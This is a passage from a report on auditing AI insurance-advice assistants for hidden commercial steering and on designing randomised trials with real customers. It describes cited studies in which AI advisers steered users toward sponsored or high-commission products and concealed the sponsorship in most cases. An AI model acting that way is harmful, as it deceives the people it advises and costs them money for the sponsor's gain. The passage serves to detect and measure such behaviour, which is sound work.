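Swapping the sponsor separates steering from an ordinary preference for one insurer, because an assistant that favours a famous brand will do so whoever is paying. The two runs without payments show how much the advice changes by chance. When Bakshi and colleagues made this check in their study of investment advice, repeating an identical request moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance couldn't explain the 24 to 35 points they saw when the answer about risk changed.

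The auditor can then compare each run that has a sponsor with one that has none:

steering effect = (recommendations that changed to the paying plan − recommendations that changed away from it) ÷ all pairs

Each customer provides two pairs, one for each sponsor. Suppose 500 customers provide 1,000 pairs, and 100 recommendations change to the paying plan while 20 change away from it. The steering effect is then 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percentage points. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancel out.

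The auditor should also measure the effect in dollars, by subtracting overspending without a sponsor from overspending with one. If each change to the paying plan costs the customer $500 and each change away saves $500, the average loss per pair is only $40, even though the customer would lose $500 in 100 of the pairs.

Some of the menus should include a dominated plan that pays the highest commission. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a similar test with a simulated investment adviser. It counts a recommendation as deceptive only if the adviser picks the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the most volatile value. No customer's preferences could justify that choice, so the result is easy to interpret. But an assistant could pass this test and still steer people towards one of two reasonable options, such as Medicare Advantage and Medigap, so other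 menus should include close calls.

Small errors in the software that runs an audit can greatly change the result. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight study from its written description, they found three such errors. In one, the AI judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of around 65%. In another, the judge was given the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as a disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Auditors should publish their code and every reply. They should also have the assistant give the exact name of the plan it recommends, so that a simple program can check it.

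Outside auditors usually can't change a company's instructions to its assistant, but they can watch what happens when real commissions change. *Intermediaries in the Medicare Market* (Shen and Kallus, 2024) is a registered study of this kind on human agents. Secret shoppers follow a script written so that traditional Medicare is the right choice, and the researchers record whether the agent recommends Medicare Advantage instead. The shoppers also ask for a Medigap policy, and the researchers subtract the premium of the cheapest identical policy from the premium of the recommended one.

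Shen and Kallus planned 650 to 950 calls, some timed to compare advice before and after commissions change. They hadn't posted results when they last updated the registration in March 2026. They also plan to compare each recommended premium with the cheapest one from the insurers that the agent works with. This shows whether the agent chose badly from the policies they sell or didn't sell the best one. The same script would work on a broker's AI assistant, which could take hundreds of test calls in a day.

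### Why sales and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Companies already track enrolment and customer satisfaction because both are easy to record, but neither measures whether the advice was good.

The enrolment rate, or conversion rate, counts a sale the same whether the customer gains or loses from it. This is the problem with the figures eHealth (2026) reported for its voice agent. Liu makes the same criticism of travel companies that test versions of an assistant and keep the one that sells more.

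Good advice can even get lower satisfaction ratings than bad advice. Someone who rightly chose Plan A and then had $4,000 of bills would pay $2,400 out of pocket and might be furious. Someone who wrongly chose Plan B at $3,000 and stayed healthy would waste $1,800 without ever seeing a bill for it. Customers can reliably judge whether an assistant was polite and easy to understand, which is useful to know, but they can't see what the other plans would have cost them.

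Whether people switch plans the next year is somewhat more informative. In Gruber and colleagues' study, customers were 7 percentage points less likely to switch if their randomly assigned agent's typical recommendation scored three points higher on the tool's 100-point scale. But many people stay in bad plans out of inertia, so a low switching rate alone is weak evidence of good advice.

### A trial with real customers

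Tests on past claims can show whether an assistant recommends good plans, but not whether people ask for its help, understand it and act on it. That requires a randomised trial. People due to choose a plan would go into one of four groups:

| Group | What people get | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | The usual reminders and official websites | What people would have done anyway |
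| Calculator | Each plan's total yearly cost, based on their own details | Whether the figures are enough |
| Human counsellor | A session with someone who earns the same whichever plan they choose | Whether an assistant can match a person |
| AI assistant | A conversation, using the same calculator and plan data | What the conversation adds |

The calculator group is important because an assistant's success might come entirely from the calculator behind it. If both groups did equally well, a simple web page would be enough.

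The comparison also depends on whether counsellors give advice face to face or by phone. In the mystery-shopper study, they gave accurate and complete answers to 52% of questions face to face but only 36% by phone. An assistant could therefore look better than human advisers just because the trial compared it with phone calls. The counsellors should also be no easier to reach than in real life, since many of the shoppers' attempts to get help failed.

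The researchers should assign people to groups before finding out who wants help, because Bundorf and colleagues found that the people likely to gain most were the least likely to sign up. The researchers should then compare everyone offered the assistant, including those who never opened it, with everyone in the group without extra help. If 1,000 people get the offer and 200 of them use the assistant and save $300 each, the average saving is $60 per person offered it. The company could truthfully advertise a $300 saving, but an employer deciding whether to buy the assistant for all its workers needs the $60 figure.

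Some people in the group given no extra help will ask ChatGPT anyway. The researchers can't prevent this, but they can ask everyone afterwards what they used. The trial would then measure what the assistant adds to the help people already find for themselves.

The control group also helps evaluators avoid mistaking ordinary learning for a benefit of the assistant. *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D* (2011) found that people reduced their overspending by an average of $298 between the programme's first and second years, and that 81% of them improved. If an assistant had launched between those years, anyone who simply compared overspending before and after would have credited it with the whole $298.

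The main measure should be the overspending of the plan each person enrols in, because researchers can calculate it soon after enrolment and it depends much less on luck than realised cost does. Judging by the margins of error in Kling and colleagues' trial of letters about drug plans, about 440 people split between two groups would usually be enough to detect a $100 difference in expected cost. Detecting the same difference in realised cost would take about 15,000 people, or about 30,000 with four groups, and probably more for plans that also cover hospital care.

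Researchers should follow people's claims for a full year. The California trial followed 42,470 households for six months, so a study of this size is possible. Claims would show whether the forecasts were accurate and whether people ended up with bills from doctors outside their network. A survey would have to cover what claims miss, such as care people skipped and money they borrowed.

Researchers should also report the trial's results separately by income and by how well people understood insurance beforehand. An average saving of $60 could mean that the half who understood insurance best saved $200 while the other half lost $80. Detecting a difference between two halves as reliably as an overall effect of the same size takes about four times as many people, so researchers would have to plan for the larger sample from the start.

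The assistant in the trial should have no sponsor, because it would be wrong to steer real people into worse plans to see how much they lose. The company should also keep the assistant on the same version throughout enrolment, so that the researchers know which version they tested.

Even a very good trial that randomizes individuals would not measure an assistant's effect on premiums. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) estimated that better individual choices would make adverse selection substantially worse at one large firm. To measure the effect on premiums, researchers would have to give the assistant to everyone at some randomly chosen employers and to nobody at others, then compare premiums over several years.
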